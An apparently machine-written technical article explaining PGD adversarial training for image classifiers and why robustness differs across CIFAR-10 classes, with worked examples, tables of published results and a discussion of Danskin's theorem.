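# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent and the unequal robustness of classes

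## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured class by class

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An image classifier that labels ordinary photographs well will usually fail on copies with small, deliberately chosen changes, often too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training teaches the classifier with such altered images, and its standard form finds the changes with an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD). But it lowers accuracy on unaltered images, overfits in a way ordinary training does not, and protects some kinds of object far better than others, even when the training data contain equal numbers of each. Researchers often discuss this last problem as one of fairness, meaning equal performance across the classes a model predicts, such as cats and ships, not across groups of people.

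### What a classifier computes

The input to an image classifier is a list of numbers. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the list through layers of arithmetic, whose adjustable coefficients are called weights, and produces one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1 and serve as probabilities. The network's prediction is the class with the largest probability.

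A loss function measures how bad a network's answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives the correct class $y$. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes as each number it depends on increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust them and lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

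Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for the result of such an attack, an input that the network gets wrong although it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. They altered photographs until AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled each one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. Random changes are far less harmful. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

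*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear model. Suppose a score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ can shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$ by moving every input in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the shift is about $96m$. If all the weights have equal magnitude and the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is only about $1.7m$.

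### The set of allowed changes

Robustness is defined relative to a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do to an input and what the attacker knows. In most work on adversarial training, the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights (a "white-box" attack), and may add any perturbation $\delta$ whose size stays within a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$.

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is usually measured with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value in the image by a small amount. An ℓ2 limit restricts the overall change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few.

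Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight steps in either direction. A red value of 120, for example, can end up between 112 and 128. Eight steps is about 3% of the full range, and all 3,072 values can change by that much at once. Some papers round the budget to 0.031, which is about 7.9 steps.

For ℓ2, a common budget on images of this size is 0.5, which allows a change of 2.3/255 to every value or 127/255 to a single value. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules out the single-value change but allows every value to change by 8/255, which has an ℓ2 size of 1.74. Neither budget's set of allowed changes therefore contains the other's, and robust accuracies for the two are not comparable. Neither norm tracks human vision exactly. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner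 (2016) used both as conventional stand-ins and declined to say which was best.

### Attacks, and why weak ones overestimate robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack with a specified perturbation budget, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy. An image the network misclassifies before any attack counts as an error in both clean and robust accuracy.

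The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest of the usual attacks. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

PGD takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right).$$

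The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. The attack often starts from a random point inside the set. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are the versions with 10 and 20 steps.

The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces cross-entropy with the difference between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes. In its original form, it searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. In tables of robust accuracy, "CW" often means a simpler attack, PGD run on the Carlini–Wagner loss within a fixed budget. The original attack became known for succeeding on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

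*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a rescaled difference of logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

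Evaluations combine attacks because one attack may find a harmful perturbation within the budget that another misses. A successful attack proves that such a perturbation exists, but a failed one proves very little. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and weaker attacks give looser bounds. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which established PGD as the standard training tool, tested the same network with several attacks at 8/255. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

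Adding more steps does not fix every failure of PGD. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that a computer's limited precision rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move. Large logits are enough to cause this, so multiplying all of them by 10 can make the attack fail without changing any predicted label. One network that Croce and Hein tested kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22% under their full ensemble, AutoAttack. Across 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. The drop was comparatively small for adversarially trained networks, such as one from Mądry and colleagues that went from 47.04% to 44.04%.

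These attacks are still the usual tests. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) names AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Ten leaderboard models that *Auto-ART* (2026) examined at that budget had robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69%.

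### CIFAR-10 and the measures of the class gap

Most of the experiments on class differences use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes that do not overlap, of which six are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, so a shortage of examples cannot explain why a network does worse on cats than on trucks.

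Class-wise robust accuracy is robust accuracy computed separately for the test images of each true class. When the classes are the same size, overall robust accuracy is the average of the ten class values. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) reports all ten values for a PGD-trained network under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. The table adds each class's distance from the mean and its standard error, which the last part of this section explains.

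| Class | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference from mean (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8 | +11.6 | 1.5 |
| Automobile | 71.6 | +19.4 | 1.4 |
| Bird | 39.1 | −13.1 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 25.3 | −26.9 | 1.4 |
| Deer | 36.7 | −15.5 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 38.6 | −13.6 | 1.5 |
| Frog | 57.4 | +5.2 | 1.6 |
| Horse | 59.5 | +7.3 | 1.6 |
| Ship | 63.1 | +10.9 | 1.5 |
| Truck | 66.8 | +14.6 | 1.5 |

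The mean is 52.2%. The closest class, frog, is five points above it, while four animal classes (bird, cat, deer and dog) are at least 13 points below. These four are the network's hard classes, meaning those below its average, and the other six are its easy classes.

Worst-class robust accuracy is the lowest entry, here 25.3% for cat. Best minus worst is 71.6 − 25.3 = 46.3 points. Tian and colleagues call this the maximum class-wise discrepancy. The variance across classes uses all ten values,

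$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)^2,$$

where $a_c$ is the accuracy of class $c$, $\bar a$ the mean and $C$ the number of classes. It comes to 224 squared percentage points, and its square root, the standard deviation, to 15 points. Cat alone supplies almost a third of the variance.

A model can improve by some of these measures and not by others. If automobile accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.8% and nothing else changed, best minus worst would shrink from 46.3 to 41.5 and the variance from 224 to 208, though no class had gained anything. Worst-class accuracy would stay at 25.3%. Damage to the easy classes cannot improve it, but it ignores the other nine values, so it should be reported with the average. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) use the Gini coefficient, a measure from economics that is 0 when all classes are equal and approaches 1 as the total concentrates in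 one class. For the ten accuracies above it is 0.16. They apply it to a different quantity, a guaranteed lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter a label. Cat is again usually the lowest class, in 13 of their 17 CIFAR-10 models.

All of these numbers depend on the attack. When Tian and colleagues test PGD training with FGSM, cat accuracy is 41.5% rather than 25.3%, and the gap between the best and worst classes is 39.7 points rather than 46.3. A weak attack can therefore make the class gap look smaller as well as raise the average accuracy.

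Class accuracies show how often a network misclassifies cats, but not which classes it mistakes them for. A confusion matrix shows both. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the images of the row's class that the network gave the column's label. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal, so the ten accuracies in the table above give only the diagonal. Tian and colleagues print a full cat row for another network, apparently the one they trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises predictions that change under attack. They used a modified PGD attack that rescales the logits.

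| Predicted label of 1,000 cat images | Airplane | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog | Frog | Horse | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 18 | 4 | 43 | 710 | 38 | 88 | 64 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| Under attack | 34 | 16 | 82 | 262 | 113 | 254 | 139 | 53 | 14 | 33 |

The network mislabels 290 cats without an attack, and the attack adds 448 more. Under attack, it labels cats as dogs almost as often as it labels them correctly. It labels 641 of the 738 misclassified cats as other animals and 97 as vehicles. The ratio of animal to vehicle errors is nearly the same for unperturbed images, so the attack mostly makes the network's existing confusions more frequent.

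### Sampling error

Each class accuracy on CIFAR-10 is measured on 1,000 test images and would vary somewhat with a different sample. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the test images are a random sample of $n$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For cat, at 25.3%, this is $\sqrt{0.253 \times 0.747 / 1000}$, or about 1.4 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 22.6% to 28.0%. The overall accuracy has a standard error of only about half a point because it uses ten times as many images. A difference that would be convincing in the overall accuracy may therefore be noise in a single class.

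The gap in Tian and colleagues' network is far larger than this. The best and worst classes differ by 46.3 points, with a standard error of 2 points, and sampling noise accounts for only about 2 of the 224 units of variance. Cat is almost certainly the worst class, 11 points below the next. The order of deer, dog and bird is uncertain, since all three are within 2.4 points of each other. Tian and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner tests are less precise because they used only 200 images per class, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points for cat.

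In practice, two models are compared on the same test images, which reduces the standard error of the difference between their accuracies. If each model were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 cats and both accuracies were near 25%, that standard error would be about 1.9 points, so a gain of 2 points would be weak evidence of a real improvement. Suppose instead that both are tested on the same 1,000 cats, and the second model gets 60 right that the first got wrong but gets 40 wrong that the first got right. The net gain is still 2 points, but its standard error is about 1 point. Few papers publish these two counts, so readers usually cannot do this calculation. The calculation also leaves out variation between training runs, because the same recipe with a different random start produces a different network with a different cat accuracy.

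## The minimax method of 2017: training on projected gradient descent attacks

Mądry and colleagues described PGD training in 2017. The network in the table of class accuracies, which scored 25% on cats and 72% on automobiles, was trained this way. Most of the theory and nearly all the later variants start from their training objective.

### The objective and its two problems

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average over images $x$ with labels $y$. Mądry and colleagues replace the loss at $x$ with the largest loss anywhere in the set of allowed changes:

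$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the inner problem, in which the attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss on one image while the weights stay fixed. The outer problem is to find weights that make this worst-case loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace this "minimax" form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

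A low $\rho$ is useful because it limits the error from every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has invented. If the cross-entropy loss on an image stays below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for every allowed $\delta$, the correct class always has a probability above one half, so no allowed change can alter the prediction. The share of images that some attack can break is therefore at most $\rho/0.69$. A $\rho$ of 0.07 would limit robust error to about 10%. When $\rho$ is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

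However, the guarantee holds for the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network. The loss is not a concave function of the image, so gradient ascent can stop at a lower, local maximum. Earlier work on adversarial training avoided this problem by treating the loss as linear around each image, in which case the single step of FGSM finds the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead.

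### Two steps of PGD by hand

In this example, an image has only two pixel values, 120 and 200 on the scale from 0 to 255. The budget is 8 and the step size is 2, or 8/255 and 2/255 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The attack starts from a random point in the allowed square. Suppose the random perturbation is $(+7, -3)$, so the image becomes $(127, 197)$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at this point is $(0.9, -0.2)$. PGD keeps only the signs, $(+1, -1)$, and moves each pixel by 2 in the direction of its sign, to $(129, 195)$. The first pixel is now 9 above its original value, one more than the budget allows, so the projection moves it back to 128. The second is 5 below its original value, which is within the budget, so the image after one step is $(128, 195)$.

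Suppose the new gradient at $(128, 195)$ is $(-0.1, -0.6)$. Both signs are negative, so both pixels go down by 2, to $(126, 193)$. The total perturbation is now $(+6, -7)$, which is within the budget, so the projection changes nothing. FGSM could not have reversed the first pixel, because it computes the gradient only once.

Taking the sign of the gradient makes every step change each pixel by the same amount, however small the gradient is. Mądry and colleagues used it because it makes the step size easier to choose. For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2, which can move a pixel by up to 14. This is almost the full width of its allowed range, 16, so the random start restricts the final perturbation very little.

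### Danskin's theorem

Solving the outer problem requires the gradient of $\rho$ with respect to the weights. Changing the weights alters both the loss at a given perturbation and which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which the second effect can be ignored when computing the gradient.

For a single image, write $g(\theta,\delta) = L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in S} g(\theta,\delta)$. If $g$ has a continuous gradient in $\theta$ and exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

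$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

So one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and differentiate as though $x+\delta^*$ were an ordinary training image. For example, suppose a model has one weight $\theta > 0$, one pixel $x$, and loss $-\theta(x+\delta)$. The worst perturbation is $\delta^* = -\varepsilon$, which gives $\phi(\theta) = -\theta x + \varepsilon\theta$. Its derivative is $-(x-\varepsilon)$, the same as the derivative of the loss with the attacked pixel fixed at $x-\varepsilon$.

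Most networks violate these conditions because they contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,z)$ and have a kink at zero, so the loss is not continuously differentiable. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks have zero volume and that training will in practice never land on one, which seems reasonable. Their answer to the problem of inexact attacks is weaker. PGD finds a local maximum, so they apply the theorem to a smaller set $S'$ of perturbations in which that local maximum is the highest point. The resulting update lowers the loss against an attacker confined to $S'$, but it could leave a worse perturbation elsewhere in $S$ untouched. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) examines a version of the theorem for non-smooth losses and finds that it needs an optimal perturbation. A suboptimal one can give a useless update direction, and in one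 example the direction is zero and training stops.

Ties cause a subtler problem. When several perturbations attain the maximum, the theorem gives only the slope of $\phi$ in each direction $h$, and that slope is the largest of the slopes at the tied perturbations:

$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta),$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of tied perturbations. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a step against the gradient at any one of them must still lower the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. One of them, Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives the counterexample $g(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that $\phi(\theta)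 = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ ties. Choose $\delta = 1$ and the gradient is 1, but a step in the opposite direction raises $\phi$, no matter how short the step.

The point $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum, but the same thing can happen away from a minimum. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations $a$ and $b$ tie for an image, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Training on $a$ alone changes the weights by $-\eta(1,2)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The loss at $a$ falls by $5\eta$, but the loss at $b$ rises by $3\eta$, so the worst-case loss also rises. A change of $-\eta(1,0)$ would have lowered both losses by $\eta$. The original proof establishes that $\phi$ rises along the gradient. The next step, that $\phi$ falls in the opposite direction, would follow if $\phi$ were differentiable, but it is not differentiable at a tie.

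Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties are normal. In Cevher's measurements, perturbations optimised from different starting points stay far apart but reach similar losses. With a near-tie, the theorem still holds, but only for steps small enough that the perturbation with the second-highest loss does not become the one with the highest.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction, which raised robustness faster than PGD training early in a CIFAR-10 run and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training does better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of each batch), and they say that current theory cannot explain why. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) shares most practitioners' view that the theorem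 "does not strictly apply" but the method works well against the kind of perturbation used in training. The main support for training at the attacked point is therefore empirical. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

### The training loop and its cost

A single update of PGD training goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
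2. Give each image a random perturbation within the budget.
3. With the weights fixed, run $K$ steps of PGD on each image.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as constants.
5. Update the weights, discard the perturbations and go on to the next batch.

PGD training has to compute new perturbations for every update because the weights have changed. An ordinary update needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while an update with $K$ attack steps needs $K+1$ of each. Mądry and colleagues therefore needed eight of each for their CIFAR-10 networks and 41 for their networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they used 40 steps. The attack's backward passes take less computation because they need no gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate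 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Training on a single FGSM step needs only two passes, but Mądry and colleagues found that it failed badly at this budget. They trained a narrow residual network and a version ten times as wide, each in three ways, and attacked all six networks at 8/255.

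| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under FGSM (%) | Under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Both FGSM-trained networks are more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, though a real attack should never raise accuracy. This happens because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the networks have learned to infer the label from the perturbation, an effect known as label leaking. Both networks have 0% accuracy against PGD.

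Later researchers have made one-step training much more reliable. Its characteristic failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network abruptly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks during training. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in about half of its runs and adds a safeguard that prevented collapse in all four runs on CIFAR-10. The resulting networks averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On a second suite of strong attacks they reached 50.44%, against 50.51% for multi-step PGD training with averaged weights. One-step training can still fail at larger perturbation budgets. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, came within about a point of ten-step PGD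 training at 8/255 (22.68% against 23.78%). At 32/255 it fell to zero, while PGD training kept 4.13%.

### Does PGD solve the inner problem?

The case for PGD rests on an experiment with random restarts. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly from random points around images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In each run the loss rose quickly and then levelled off. Across roughly 100,000 restarts, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. If the loss around an image had a few high peaks that were hard to find, different runs would have ended at very different losses, and training on the result of one run would be unreliable.

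The runs had reached different peaks. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed changes, which would be an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The set therefore contains many separate peaks of nearly equal height, and PGD reliably reaches one of them.

From this Mądry and colleagues conjectured that PGD is a universal "first-order adversary", meaning that no attack that relies only on gradients will find much higher losses. A network that withstands PGD would then withstand all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it. They acknowledged that isolated points of higher loss may exist, but claimed that gradient methods would rarely find them.

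However, similar losses can come with different numbers of errors, because a tiny increase in loss can change the predicted label of an image near the boundary between two classes. On MNIST, accuracy was 93.2% against a single run of 40-step PGD, 90.4% against the worst of 20 such runs, and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps.

Cevher also points out that a perturbation can raise the cross-entropy loss without causing a mistake. Suppose one perturbation leaves three classes with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, with the correct class first. The loss is 1.08, but the prediction is still right. Another perturbation leaves them at 0.40, 0.60 and 0, which gives a loss of 0.92 and a wrong prediction. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will choose the first perturbation, which is harmless. An attack can avoid this by comparing the correct class's logit with each wrong class's logit in turn,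 and several of the stronger attacks that came later do something similar.

### The 2017 results and what stronger attacks did to them

Mądry and colleagues argue that a robust network needs more capacity, meaning more adjustable weights, than an ordinary one. A simple boundary that separates two sets of points may still cut through the small boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more. They tested this on MNIST by starting with a network with only two filters in its first layer and repeatedly doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits under ordinary training but learned nothing useful under PGD training. On CIFAR-10, as the table shows, widening the network raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 7.9 points but its robust accuracy by only 2.1.

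Accuracy was 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, each under the strongest attack tried. The MNIST figure is much higher even though its budget, 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, is almost ten times as large. Part of the reason is that digits are mostly black and white. The robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each of the three compared single pixels with a threshold. A dark pixel that stays below the threshold after the attack has no effect on later layers. This method doesn't work for colour photographs. It was also not enough by itself on MNIST, since PGD fooled a network on every test image when the researchers built these features in by hand without adversarial training.

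To test whether other attacks would lower the reported accuracy, Mądry and colleagues released networks trained by the same method and invited attacks on them in *mnist challenge* (2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (2017). The MNIST network's accuracy was initially 89.62% under 100-step PGD with 50 restarts, in November 2017. By August 2021 the best submission had lowered it to 88.00%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 88.25%. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was initially 47.04% under one run of 20-step PGD. In August 2018, ten restarts lowered it to 45.21% and a stronger attack lowered it to 44.71%. AutoAttack later lowered it to 44.04%.

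These losses are small compared with those AutoAttack caused in several other published defences. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained on PGD, but a network trained some other way may pass a PGD test and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

### The current record

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network now ranks 79th on RobustBench. A network by Bartoldson and colleagues has the highest confirmed robust accuracy at 8/255, 73.71% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a survey from October 2026, still lists this network as the state of the art.

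Some sources give a higher figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network, and this operation obstructs the gradients that AutoAttack relies on. An attack that uses an approximate gradient for the operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Both models are far more robust than the typical published model. Bunzel's average over 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard is 53.44%.

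Bartoldson and colleagues' training loop still resembles the one from 2017, with ten PGD steps of size 2/255, but they used the TRADES loss and averaged the weights over the course of training. The larger changes were in scale. The network has 94 layers and trained on 300 million images from generative models, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

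To decide how to divide that effort between a larger network and more images, they first trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images as good as real ones, it is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More weights shrink the first term and more images the second. Nothing shrinks $E$, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. When the images are good, the most efficient plan is to increase $N$ and $D$ at roughly the same rate.

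Reaching that ceiling by scale alone would take around $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The ceiling may come from the attacked images rather than the networks. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of these images right, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original label. At smaller scales, robust accuracy is still improving by fractions of a percentage point. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) raised it from 67.31% to 67.86% for a 28-layer network.

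### The objective as an average over classes

All these records are averages, and so is the objective behind them. Let $\pi_k$ be the share of images that belong to class $k$, and let $\rho_k(\theta)$ be the expected worst-case loss on images of that class alone. Grouping the images by class gives

$$\rho(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \rho_k(\theta).$$

On CIFAR-10 every $\pi_k$ is 0.1. Minimising the sum puts no separate limit on any of its terms, so an update that raises the loss for cats still lowers the sum if the losses for the other nine classes fall by a larger total amount.

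Suppose there are only three classes, equally common, and training can arrive at either of two settings of the weights.

| | Cat loss | Dog loss | Automobile loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Weights B | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

B is better by the minimax objective, but the typical probability the network gives the correct label of an attacked cat falls from 15% to 12% (these are $e^{-1.9}$ and $e^{-2.1}$). For automobiles, which were already the easiest class, it rises from 50% to 61%.

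Training on the average loss already gives hard images more weight in each update. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is $p_y - 1$, so its magnitude is 0.9 for an attacked cat image with a correct-class probability of 0.1, but only 0.2 for an automobile image at 0.8. However, this magnitude can never exceed 1 per image, and a class with a tenth of the images cannot outweigh the rest if their gradients push the shared weights in the opposite direction. Training can therefore settle where the weighted gradients of the ten classes cancel, even though the gradient for cats is still far from zero.

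Ordinary training also minimises an average over classes, but its results are less unequal, partly because the average loss is lower. Losses are never negative, so no class can have a loss greater than $\rho/\pi_k$, which on CIFAR-10 is ten times the average. An average of 0.02 therefore limits each class to at most 0.2, while an average of 1.2 allows a class to reach 12, which rules out almost nothing. Average accuracy also allows large gaps between classes. An average of 45.8% is compatible with one class at zero and the other nine at 50.9%, and even the record of 73.71% is compatible with one class at zero and the rest at 81.9%.

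Mądry and colleagues reported a sign that classes were treated unequally in an appendix on their MNIST networks. A network's last layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's logit regardless of the image. In the two adversarially trained networks they inspected, these biases differed widely between classes and followed much the same pattern, although the networks had started from different random weights. They suggest that some classes are very vulnerable to attack, so the network learns to predict them less readily. Lowering a class's bias makes it harder for an attack to push other images into that class, but easier to push the class's own borderline images out. Their tables of results give only overall accuracy, so they do not show which digits lost accuracy as a result.

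An objective can also protect the worst class explicitly. Cevher lists one such objective, $\min_\theta \max_k \rho_k(\theta)$, under the heading of class fairness. It replaces the average over classes with the largest class loss, so it would select weights A, where the cat loss is 1.9, even though their average loss is higher.

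## The cost of robustness in clean accuracy

PGD training makes a network worse at classifying ordinary images. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points for the wide network and 13.3 points for the narrow one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, measured how this drop grows with the perturbation budget. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 at three budgets and attacked each version within the budget used to train it.

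| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.20 | below 1 at every budget |
| PGD, 2/255 | 89.64 | 69.92 |
| PGD, 4/255 | 86.54 | 57.79 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 79.57 | 41.93 |

Mixing clean images into every batch recovers some of the lost clean accuracy but reduces robustness. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, batches that were half clean and half attacked raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points and lowered robust accuracy by 4.4.

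PGD training improved clean accuracy when Tsipras and colleagues used few training images, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and eventually PGD training did worse than ordinary training. It was reasonable to expect a benefit because adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, like adding flipped or shifted copies of the training images, and augmentation usually improves accuracy.

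### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues explain the loss of clean accuracy with a two-class problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. The calculations below use $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$.

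The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature. The best classifier adds up the log odds from all the features. The first feature contributes $\pm\log(0.95/0.05)$, or about $\pm 2.9$, while each weak feature contributes $2\eta x_i$. Together the weak features contribute 18 on average in favour of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 6, so the first feature changes the answer on only about 0.1% of inputs.

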